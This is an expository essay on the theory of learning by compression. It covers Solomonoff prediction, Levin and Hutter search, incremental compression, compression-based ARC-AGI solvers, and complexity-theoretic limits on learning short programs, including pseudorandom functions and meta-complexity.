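Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the bound doesn't prove that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. People often take it as a proof because the predictor prefers simplicity and is reliable, from which they infer that a preference for simplicity must lead to the truth.

The proof of the bound requires only that μ have a weight greater than zero, not that short programs have more weight than long ones. If a predictor gives μ a weight of w, the same proof limits its total expected squared error to ln(1/w)/2. A predictor that gave its largest weights to very complex sources would therefore also converge, provided that it included the true source.

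Sterkenburg makes this precise with a theorem that two classes of predictor are the same. The first contains the predictors produced by feeding coin tosses to universal machines. The second contains the weighted averages over all sources that a program can approximate from below, with any computable set of positive weights. He concludes that the real assumption behind Solomonoff's method is that a computable process generates the data. The theorem shows that the method is reliable if that assumption holds, but this gives no independent reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

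I would put the remaining role of length more modestly.

Infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if nearly all of them are tiny, so any such predictor must give very little weight to most long programs. A source's weight sets the upper bound on the predictor's total squared error, which is about 3.5 for a weight of one in a thousand and 347 for a weight of 2^(−1,000). Favoring short programs makes sense if the sources people meet tend to have short descriptions in the chosen language, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

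### The case for an unbounded ideal

Defenders often describe Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard for comparison, not a method for practical use. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes this case with the history of chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows from a position by necessity, as each step does in algebra. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon already knew what such a machine had to compute, while Poe was confused about the task itself. On this view, Solomonoff similarly showed what an ideal learner would have to compute.

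The history of MDL supports this defence, because an uncomputable ideal helped produce a method that statisticians use. Sterkenburg quotes Rissanen as calling algorithmic complexity his "main source of inspiration" for MDL, although Rissanen added that almost everything about the theory had to change before it became practical.

Commenters on the dialogue raised two good objections. A reader, gjm, pointed out that perfect chess requires a finite amount of computation, while Solomonoff's method requires an infinite amount. Shannon also described a limited search that real machines could carry out, but a comparably limited version of Solomonoff's predictor would still need far too much computation to be useful. John Maxwell compared Solomonoff's method to sorting a list by trying every possible order. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but an ordinary sorting algorithm needs fewer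 than 100 comparisons and doesn't resemble the exhaustive method.

Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal offers much guidance even as something to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation to some universal predictor, given a suitable choice of machine and time limit, so the aim of approximating such a predictor gives no reason to prefer one computable method over another.

Yudkowsky grants part of this in the version of his dialogue published on Arbital as *Solomonoff induction*. One speaker says that an unbounded solution lets people start working out how to do the task efficiently. The other replies that this "may well require new insights into the structure of the problem", and the first agrees. Chess needed several such insights. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, stops examining a move once it has found a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. At best, it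 examines about the square root of the number of positions that exhaustive search would. Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 possible games, so even the square root was too many to search, and programs also needed a way to judge a position without playing it out.

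## How can short programs be found faster than by trying them all?

The simplest way to find a short program that fits the data is to try every program in order of length. Each additional bit doubles the number of programs, so there are about a million of 20 bits, a billion of 30 bits and 1.3 × 10^30 of 100 bits. Some programs also never halt, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so a learner that waited for each program to finish would eventually get stuck. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a search method that avoids getting stuck and also weighs a program's length against its speed.

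### Levin search

Levin's universal search works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring a number or finding a program that prints a given string. In phase i of the search, the computer runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the length of p, and checks whatever the program prints. In phase 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024, and a 30-bit program gets one. If nothing passes the check, the next phase restarts each program with twice as many steps.

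To work out the cost, assume that no program is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs is then at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. If p needs t steps to solve the problem, including the time to check its answer, the search will succeed by the first phase in which 2^(i − l(p)) is at least t. In that phase, 2^i is less than 2 × 2^(l(p)) × t. All the earlier phases together take fewer than 2^i steps, so the whole search takes fewer than

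4 × 2^(l(p)) × t

steps. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, that is about 4 billion.

The base-2 logarithm of 2^(l(p)) × t is l(p) + log2 t. The Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that print x. Kt(x) sets no time limit but adds one bit for every doubling of the running time, whereas the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) considers only programs that meet a fixed time limit. The sum is 35 for a 10-bit program that takes 2^25 steps and 30 for a 20-bit program that takes 2^10 steps, so Levin search finds the longer program first.

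The factor 2^(l(p)) doesn't depend on the size of the input, so if a polynomial-time method for factoring exists, Levin search also factors in polynomial time, even though nobody knows the method. But if that method takes 1,000 bits to write down, Levin search could take about 4 × 10^301 times as long. Even *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, which recommends compression as the route to general intelligence, says universal search takes a lot of computation and is rarely applicable in practice.

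In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar penalty for running time into a prior for prediction. Under his speed prior, the outputs that a Levin-style search can't compute within t steps have a combined probability of about 1/t. Data that take more than 2^50 steps to produce therefore have a combined probability of about 1 in 10^15, however short the programs that print them. A computer can calculate this prior's predictions, unlike those of Solomonoff's prior, but they will be worse if the data come from a slow process.

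### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the factor 2^(l(p)) from the running time. His algorithm starts with a program that computes some function correctly but perhaps slowly, and looks for a faster one. It spends 10% of its time listing formal proofs to find any showing that another program computes the same function within a certain time bound. It spends another 10% calculating those bounds for the given input, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far.

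Let p be any program that provably computes the function within t_p(x) steps on input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. If the bound is quick to calculate, then for large enough inputs the algorithm takes little more than five times as long as the fastest method with a proof, including methods that nobody has discovered. It also handles problems that Levin search can't, such as multiplying matrices, where checking an answer can take as long as finding one.

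The difficulty is the size of the constants. Hutter's formula for c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits, multiplied by a term that grows with L^2. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the first factor alone is more than 8 × 10^302 steps. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), or about 6 × 10^46 for a 100-bit program with a 50-bit time bound. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and offers the theorem partly as a warning against ignoring them.

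Hutter also derives the corollary that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it, and that longer programs can save only a limited number of steps. This doesn't mean that compactness and speed go together in practice, because the short, fast program in the proof is Hutter's own algorithm, which has to search for the fast method again every time it runs. On a real computer, the search would probably take too long to find that method, and the algorithm would just keep running the slow program it started with.

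### Five parts of 20 bits

In *A theory of incremental compression*, Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) attribute these enormous constants to the fact that such methods all search for the entire program at once. Finding the program in parts can be vastly faster.

Imagine two locks, each with a random 100-bit key. The first lock opens if all 100 bits are right and otherwise does nothing. Finding its key takes up to 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, trials, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion trials per second. The second lock divides the key into five blocks of 20 bits and has a lamp beside each block that lights when the block is right. Each block can be found separately in at most 2^20 trials, so all five take at most about 5.2 million trials, or five thousandths of a second at the same rate.

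Both keys are 100 bits long, and almost certainly neither has a much shorter description. The search times differ only because of the lamps, which are part of the lock, not the key. A learner therefore can't work out from a solution's length how long it will take to find. Levin search could in principle discover the block-by-block method, since the programs it runs include one that uses the lamps, but it would have to find that program first, and the time this takes doubles with each bit of the program's length.

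Less reliable tests save less time. If each lamp also lights for one wrong block in a thousand, about 1,050 candidates survive for each block. Their 1.3 × 10^15 combinations then have to be tried on the lock, which takes up to 15 days. The search time also depends on the size of the largest block. If the key consists of a 60-bit block and a 40-bit block, the search takes up to 37 years, nearly all of it on the 60-bit block.

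With real programs, a learner rarely gets a signal showing which parts are correct. If it sees only whether the whole program succeeds, it has to work out which parts contributed to the result. This problem is called credit assignment, and Baum tried to solve it with auctions among the parts.

### One feature at a time

Sometimes the data themselves provide a test for each part. In Franz and colleagues' scheme, a "feature" of a string x is a function f that rebuilds x from another string r, the residual, where

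l(f) + l(r) < l(x).

A learner can search for one feature at a time. Each feature it finds compresses the data a little, and it then looks for a feature of the residual, until it can compress no further. Each reduction in length is a sign that the learner has found something real, even before it knows the rest of the program.

For example, suppose a string consists of 50 runs of 1s, with a 0 after each run. The first run has 100 digits, the next 101, and so on up to 149, which makes 6,275 digits in total. One feature rebuilds the string from a list of the run lengths. The learner can obtain this list by counting, without guessing. The list takes only 400 bits, since each of its 50 numbers is below 256 and fits in 8 bits. A second feature rebuilds the list from its first number and its length, since each number is one more than the last. The final residual takes fewer than 20 bits, and the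 two functions that go with it are short.

Franz and colleagues prove that if the learner always chooses the shortest feature, the features carry almost no information about one another, and the total length comes close to K(x). They also prove that every compressible string has at least one feature, though this feature may be the entire shortest program, with an empty residual. When a string has no shorter feature, searching for its features is no faster than searching for the whole program.

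### Learning from earlier problems

Separate tests can also come from separate problems. Given only one scrambled Rubik's cube, Levin search would probably not find a general method. Any position can be solved in at most 20 turns, each chosen from 18 possibilities, so a list of the right turns takes about 83 bits. A program that could solve any scramble would almost certainly be longer. After up to about 10^25 trials, the search would end with a list that was useless for the next scramble. A general method justifies its extra length only if the learner has many scrambles to solve.

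In later work, Solomonoff combined Levin's search with an ordered series of training problems. After each problem, the learner names the useful pieces of the solution and gives shorter codes to those that occur more often. A piece that makes up one in 16 of the pieces used gets a 4-bit code, even if it originally took 20 bits to write. A solution that combines five such pieces then takes 20 bits instead of 100, and finding it takes about a million trials instead of 10^30. Solomonoff tried to arrange the series so that each new problem would need about the same amount of search.

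Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver reuses code more directly. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, and the other half on programs built from scratch. If the old program has 60 bits and the new problem needs 15 more, the search takes about 65,000 trials instead of 2^75, ignoring differences in running time. If the old program doesn't help, the search takes only twice as long as starting from scratch.

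Both schemes need a series of problems whose solutions share parts, and whoever chooses the series supplies much of the structure. Baum says evolution played that role for human minds.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

A recent experiment tested how far description length can guide a search with no earlier problems to learn from. It used ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule, such as colouring the boxes in a grid according to their position. The solver sees a few input grids, typically three, with the outputs the rule produces, and has two attempts to work out the output for a new input. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private version of the test.

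Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to find the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle. The program must reproduce every known grid exactly but can put anything in the unknown one. They expected the shortest such program to fill in the unknown grid by the same rule as the others.

The system CompressARC avoids trying every program by fixing most of the program in advance. It feeds random numbers into a small neural network, a formula with about 76,000 adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs a probability for each colour in each cell. The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers, plus the number needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights and the distribution of the random numbers in small steps that shorten the description.

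CompressARC trains from scratch on each puzzle, without using any others. With 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which take about 20 minutes on one graphics card, it solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image-processing network that trained only on each puzzle's own examples solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. But a brute-force search through possible rules, with no neural network, scored 40% on the private set in 2024.

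One of Liao and Gu's case studies suggests why gradient descent can succeed where trying every program would be hopeless. The puzzle shows a grid of boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, CompressARC had reproduced the lines between the boxes. After 200 it was filling the boxes with patches of colour, and after 350 it had matched the colours to the directions. By the end, its random numbers encoded little more than the positions of the lines and a table of colours and directions. Each part shortens the description even before the others are found, so the search can find them one at a time. But in some repeat runs, one part lost its information early and never recovered, and CompressARC typically got the puzzle wrong.

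### What the network's design supplied

In a blog version of *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu present these results as evidence that lossless compression is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". That claim is too strong, because they built much of the puzzles' structure into the network by hand. The network handles a puzzle the same way when its colours are swapped, its examples are reordered, or its grids are rotated or reflected. It also has operations that shift information by one cell or carry it across the grid in any of eight directions.

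Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help them design these operations, and they believe specific layers of the network account for specific abilities. CompressARC can fill gaps, crop a grid and join dots with lines, but it can't count, duplicate an image or plan ahead.

Liao and Gu defend their elaborate design by arguing that a program that prints every puzzle has to include the design only once, so the design adds few bits per puzzle. This is a fair way to count description length, but it leaves out the search for the design, which they did themselves.

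The count also leaves out the weights, which differ for every puzzle. Liao and Gu admit that this is "somewhat reckless". At the usual 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take about 2.4 million bits. A puzzle with three examples and a new input has seven grids, which take only about 21,000 bits to write out in full, even at the largest size. The weights could therefore easily store a whole puzzle without adding to the count.

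The built-in symmetries limit this. For instance, the network treats all colours alike, so it can give one colour a special role only by using the random numbers, which do count towards the total. The description length that CompressARC minimises is therefore a useful guide largely because of the symmetries. But in another case study, Liao and Gu suspect that the network moved information about individual cells out of the random numbers and into the weights.

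A specialised network isn't essential. The blog post *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes a plain transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that scored 27.5% on the public evaluation puzzles after two hours of training from scratch. It learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, which its author regards as a form of compression. But it trained on all the puzzles together, without the answers to the evaluation puzzles, and on up to 800 recoloured, rotated and reflected versions of each one. The data therefore supplied the symmetries that Liao and Gu built into their network. The author lists other possible reasons for the score, including how the network encodes positions, and had not yet tested them separately.

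*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) tests a built-in symmetry more directly. It compares three small networks trained on nine-by-nine Sudokus, where only one network was designed to treat the digits as interchangeable. That network solved 94% of new nine-by-nine puzzles, against 72% and 64% for the others. It also solved 95% of four-by-four puzzles, while the others solved none. The symmetry probably explains most of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, since the same network also did slightly better than the others on mazes when the researchers turned the symmetry off.

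Researchers can also mistake differences in training for differences in design. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained two networks on ARC-AGI-1 with the same range of budgets. More training on the test puzzles' own examples raised both networks' scores in every setting, but only one network depended heavily on earlier training with other puzzles.

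### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Large pretrained models have since nearly solved the benchmark. The *Results* scoreboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, while CompressARC had scored 4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because these models start each puzzle with what they learned from enormous amounts of other data, while CompressARC starts only with what its designers gave it.

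The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra approached a maze game with guards and moving patrols when it could write and run its own code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Like the lamps on the second lock, such comparisons can reveal a mistake in one part before the whole solution is complete.

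## How hard is it to find a short description that exists?

No known method quickly finds a short description whenever one exists, and complexity theorists have good evidence that none can. But the difficulty depends on the form the description must take. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant published the standard example in 1988.

### Three terms or a million clauses

Suppose a bank has three lists of conditions and approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one list. Each condition requires the applicant to have or lack a particular feature. Logicians call such a rule a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, and each list is a term. With 100 features there are about 10^143 such formulas, so 476 bits are enough to write one down. By the Occam theorem, if a learner finds a formula that fits about 6,700 examples, we can be 99% confident that the formula's error is at most 5%.

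Pitt and Valiant proved that finding a 3-term formula that fits the examples is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for this would also give a fast way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

A network can be turned into labelled examples with one feature for each point. Each point gives a positive example, with a 0 for that point and 1s everywhere else. Each line gives a negative example, with 0s for its two ends and 1s everywhere else. A triangle gives the positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and the negative examples 001, 010 and 100.

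If the network has a valid colouring, some 3-term formula fits the examples. Its red term requires a 1 for every point that isn't red. This term accepts the example for each red point, because the only 0 in that example is at the red point. It rejects the example for each line, because at least one end of the line isn't red. The blue and green terms work the same way. For the triangle, the formula accepts anything with at least two 1s.

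Any formula that fits also gives a valid colouring, if each point takes the colour of a term that accepts its example. If a line joined two red points, the red term would accept both points' examples. Those examples have opposite values at both points, so the red term couldn't contain a condition on either point. It would then also accept the line's example, because that differs from the other two only at those points. But the line's example is negative, so the formula wouldn't fit.

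Allowing a small error doesn't help. If a network produces 1,000 equally likely examples, a formula with an error below 0.1% must fit them all.

The difficulty disappears if the learner can write its hypothesis as a 3-CNF formula ("conjunctive normal form"). This is a list of clauses that must all hold, each made of up to three conditions joined by "or". Any 3-term formula can be converted to this form by writing one clause for each way of choosing one condition from each term. If some term holds, every clause holds, because each clause includes a condition from that term. If all three terms fail, each contains a condition that fails, and the clause made of those three conditions fails too.

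A learner can find a 3-CNF formula by elimination. With 100 features, it starts with all of the about 1.3 million possible clauses and deletes every clause that some positive example violates. It never deletes a clause that belongs to the target, so the remaining clauses still reject every negative example.

This hypothesis can take 1.3 million bits, and the Occam formula then gives a sample size of about 18 million examples instead of 6,700. But the elimination needs at most 2.4 × 10^13 checks, which take less than seven hours at a billion per second, and the learner does not have to search for the short form. Requiring the shortest form can therefore turn an easy learning problem into a hard one.

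### Functions with a secret key

Some functions, such as pseudorandom functions, cannot be learned efficiently whatever form the hypothesis takes. Anyone who has a pseudorandom function's secret key can compute it quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from random bits.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from a generator that stretches 256 random-looking bits into 512. The function starts with a 256-bit key. For each bit of the input, it applies the generator to the current 256 bits, then keeps the left half of the result if the input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. After the last input bit, it outputs the first bit of what remains. A 128-bit input takes 128 applications of the generator, although there are 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs.

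The key and a short program describe all of those outputs. By the Occam formula, a key that fits 3,641 examples has at most 5% error, with 99% confidence. But trying every key could take about 10^77 attempts.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can do much better than guessing. Suppose a sealed box contains either a pseudorandom function with a random key or a table of coin tosses. To find out which, someone can show the learner some random inputs with the box's outputs, then ask it to predict the output for a new input. If the box contains coin tosses, the learner will be right half the time. If the learner is right 51% of the time on the keyed function, repeating the test 100,000 times will identify the box with less than one chance in a thousand of a mistake, so the learner can be used to break the pseudorandom function.

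The same argument applies to any learner that can handle all small circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. With its key built in, the pseudorandom function is a small circuit, so an efficient learner for every circuit of that size would break it. Goldberg and colleagues show that this holds even if the learner can choose which inputs to see labelled. Valiant had already noticed the conflict with cryptography in 1984, in the paper that introduced PAC learning.

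Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The limit on learning therefore doesn't depend on any particular cipher.

### Measuring compressibility

Pseudorandom functions also limit compression. A program of a few thousand bits can print a million outputs of such a function, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. An efficient algorithm that could reliably estimate the length of the shortest fast program would tell the two apart.

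Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to compute the complexity of a given object. Much of it concerns three problems.

| Problem | Given | Question |
|---|---|---|
| MCSP (Minimum Circuit Size Problem) | A function's output for every possible input, and a number s | Does a circuit with at most s gates compute the function? |
| Partial-MCSP | Labelled examples, and a number s | Does a circuit with at most s gates fit all the examples? |
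| MINKT (Minimum Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity) | A string x, and numbers s and t | Is K^t(x) at most s? |

All three are in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit or program by running it. So if P equals NP, a learner could quickly find the shortest efficient program that fits its data.

A learner sees only some of the inputs, so the problem it faces is Partial-MCSP. Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira proved in 2020 that this problem is NP-hard. Their proof starts from set cover, the NP-hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, according to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026).

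A medical example shows the connection. Each sick patient is a positive example, with a 1 for every test that detects the illness in that patient. One healthy patient, with a 0 on every test, is a negative example. Any circuit that fits must read at least one test that is positive for each sick patient, because otherwise it couldn't tell that patient from the healthy one. The smallest circuit therefore uses OR gates to join the smallest set of tests that includes a positive one for every sick patient.

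A learner can easily get close to this smallest circuit by repeatedly choosing the test that detects the most patients not yet detected. For 1,000 patients, this uses at most about 7.5 times as many tests as necessary. The Occam theorem requires only a reasonably short hypothesis, so for learning, the difficulty of finding a nearly shortest description matters more than the difficulty of finding the shortest one.

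Nobody has proved that MCSP or MINKT is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP), even in its exact version. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes MCSP as one of the few natural problems in NP that nobody has placed in P or proved NP-complete. *Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) adds that the simple constructions behind textbook proofs of NP-hardness cannot work for MCSP. One reason, which Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai found in 2000, is that a proof by the usual methods would also settle very difficult questions about circuit size. In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues wrote that MINKT was still not known to be NP-complete. But neither problem has a fast algorithm if one-way functions exist.

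### Programs instead of formulas

A richer language made the bank's rule easy to learn, but a learner that already uses programs has no richer language to switch to. Around 1990 Ker-I Ko asked whether learning short, efficient programs is NP-hard. He also showed that a large family of standard proof techniques could not settle the question, namely those that would work equally well if every computer could look up the answers to some extra problem.

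Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning programs is NP-hard, using a method outside that family. Roughly, given a source of labelled examples, it is NP-hard to tell whether some program of length s fits them or every program that fits is longer by a certain factor. Cavalar and colleagues explain that this factor grows with the number of input bits, n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Hirahara also proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit for a table of outputs with some entries blank.

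This rules out more than the set-cover argument does, because it also covers programs somewhat longer than the shortest. It still does not rule out a learner that finds a program of length s^2, which could be short enough for the Occam theorem if the learner had enough data.

The usual kind of proof seems unlikely to close this gap. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that if standard reductions could prove NP-hardness for learning general circuits with no restriction on the hypothesis, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP, would collapse. Most complexity theorists believe that its levels are distinct. The best evidence against a general learner that can give long answers therefore comes from cryptography.

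### From detecting structure to predicting it

An algorithm for MINKT or Partial-MCSP only outputs yes or no, while a learner has to make predictions. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how to turn an algorithm that detects structure into one that predicts.

Suppose a test reports structure in 60% of samples with genuine labels and in 50% of samples with random ones. If we replace the labels in a genuine sample of 1,000 with coin tosses, one at a time from the end, the probability that the test reports structure must fall by ten percentage points in total, or 0.01 points per replacement on average. So on average, the test is slightly more likely to report structure when a position has its true label than when it has a coin toss.

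A learner can use the test to predict an unknown label. It puts the label at a random position, guesses its value with a coin toss, and fills the positions after it with more coin tosses. If the test detects structure, the learner keeps the guess, and otherwise reverses it. By Goldberg and colleagues' formula, the prediction is right at least 50.005% of the time. Robert Schapire showed in 1990 that a method called boosting can combine many such weak predictors into an accurate one, provided the weak learner works for every source of inputs.

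Ilango, Loff and Oliveira proved that, for inputs drawn uniformly at random, an efficient learner for all small circuits exists if and only if an efficient algorithm can distinguish random labels from labels produced by a small circuit. The learner never has to search for the smallest circuit.

This approach has produced at least one learner that needs no unproved assumption. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues used it to learn circuits that include gates counting modulo a prime and have a fixed number of layers. Their learner relies on a fast test from earlier work that recognises the outputs of these circuits as structured. It must choose some of its inputs, and its running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues report that no other technique for learning these circuits is known.

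### Five learning tasks

Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks from hardest to easiest. They call a world where one of them is feasible a "learning paradise", because even the easiest is far beyond any known algorithm.

| Task | What the learner sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The start of a sequence from an unknown short, fast program that may use randomness | Nearly correct probabilities for the next block |
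| Distribution learning | Independent samples from such a program | A program that generates similar samples |
| Agnostic learning | Examples whose labels may be noisy or inconsistent | A hypothesis almost as accurate as the best small circuit |
| PAC learning | Correct labels from any small circuit, including labels for inputs the learner chooses | A hypothesis with a small error |
| Heuristic learning | Correct labels from a randomly generated small circuit | Predictions slightly better than guessing, on average |

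An efficient method for any task in the table gives one for the task below it. For example, a learner that can extrapolate can treat independent samples as a sequence, and its prediction of the next block is then a new sample. PAC learning is the case of agnostic learning in which the best circuit makes no mistakes. The step to heuristic learning is less direct, because the learner can no longer choose its inputs. An efficient PAC learner would break every pseudorandom function, and therefore every one-way function. Being able to invert one-way functions is enough to predict from random examples.

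In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and whether that difficulty can support cryptography. In the world he called Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs. In Pessiland, typical inputs can be hard, but one-way functions don't exist. All five learning tasks are feasible in Heuristica. If one-way functions exist, as secure cryptography requires, none of the five is feasible, not even heuristic learning.

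If NP problems are easy on typical inputs, as in Heuristica, an efficient algorithm can estimate K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps, to within about log n bits for every string of length n. Goldberg and colleagues show that such estimates make extrapolation possible. It is unknown whether they would also make planning or other NP problems easy.

Compression is just as closely tied to cryptography. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if, for suitable time limits t, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on a noticeable share of random strings.

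### Solomonoff prediction in polynomial time

Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem about a version of Solomonoff's predictor limited to sequences that an s-bit program can produce within t steps. The theorem assumes an efficient algorithm that takes a string x and a time limit t and returns a number that is at least K(x) and at most about log n bits above K^t(x). With such an algorithm, a predictor can find nearly correct probabilities in time polynomial in s, t and the other quantities involved.

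The obvious method is to run random programs for t steps and keep those whose output matches the data so far, but matches may be so rare that this would take far too long. A cleverer sampling method was already known, but its running time grows exponentially with the data's "computational depth", which is roughly how many bits shorter a description can get when its program has no time limit. For a 1,000-bit source, the depth can be close to 1,000, so the method could take about 2^1,000 steps.

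The new proof divides the sequence into blocks. The predictor gives the candidate programs the earlier blocks as free input and requires them to match only the beginning of the current block. Under the theorem's assumption, the depths of the blocks add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. With thousands of blocks, a typical block therefore has a depth of only about log t, so a running time exponential in that depth is polynomial in t.

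The drawback is that the sequence must be longer. Suppose a 1,000-bit source prints one bit at a time, and we want the predicted probabilities to be within ten percentage points of the true ones at 90% of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires a sequence of about 10^14 bits, while Solomonoff's unlimited predictor needs about a million. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

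The assumption is a much bigger obstacle than the amount of data. An algorithm that could estimate K^t this well for every string would make extrapolation feasible, and so would break all cryptography based on one-way functions. Still, the theorem reduces efficient Solomonoff prediction to measuring compressibility, so a learner that could measure compressibility wouldn't also need to find the shortest program.

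### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a given list of three-condition clauses.

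In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof's algorithm replaces the exponent cn with a constant times n log log n / √(log n). The improvement grows so slowly that, ignoring the constant, the exponent is still about 97% of n for a million variables and two thirds of n for 10^30. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

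Cavalar and colleagues had used a randomised form of the hypothesis three months earlier. They studied monotone formulas and circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. They showed that under this hypothesis, learning monotone formulas of size n takes at least n^(c log n) steps for some constant c > 0, even if the learner can output a much larger monotone circuit. The new algorithms refute the randomised hypothesis too, so this argument no longer supports the lower bound. Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

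Much of the result would probably hold under a weaker assumption. Cavalar and colleagues turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a learning problem of size about 2^(√n), up to a constant in the exponent. If 3-SAT needs 2^(n^0.9) steps, which the new algorithms don't rule out, the learning problem still takes more than polynomial time.

The other results in this section don't depend on the hypothesis. Pitt and Valiant's result and the hardness of Partial-MCSP matter as long as P ≠ NP. Hirahara's result requires the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP problems quickly either. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's method is far from giving subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP.

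In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He finds the second reason more convincing. The belief that one-way functions exist has weaker support in this respect, since nobody has shown that inverting them all would solve every NP problem.

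On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a new method for attacking two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 operations and found no new attack for ordinary computers. Days later, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to replace older encryption immediately. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that this warning followed separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic.

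As of December 5, 2026, no published result refutes the assumption that one-way functions exist. Breaking one system wouldn't refute it, because pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function that survives.

### Does natural data hide its patterns?

A common reply is that these results are about artificial data. Pitt and Valiant's examples encode networks that are hard to colour, which real data such as a bank's loan records probably don't do. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a fast method could still work on all the data sets people care about.

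Goldberg and colleagues make a similar point about the success of machine learning. The five tasks require a learner to handle every small circuit or every short, fast program. Practical systems aren't guaranteed to do this and aren't known to break standard cryptography, so their success doesn't contradict the theorems.

More limited classes of functions can be easy to learn. Suppose the label depends on a weighted vote among combinations of at most three features. With 100 features there are 166,751 such combinations, few enough for linear programming to find suitable weights. Small decision trees and several other kinds of rule can be learned in a similar way, though the computation required grows quickly with the size of the combinations.

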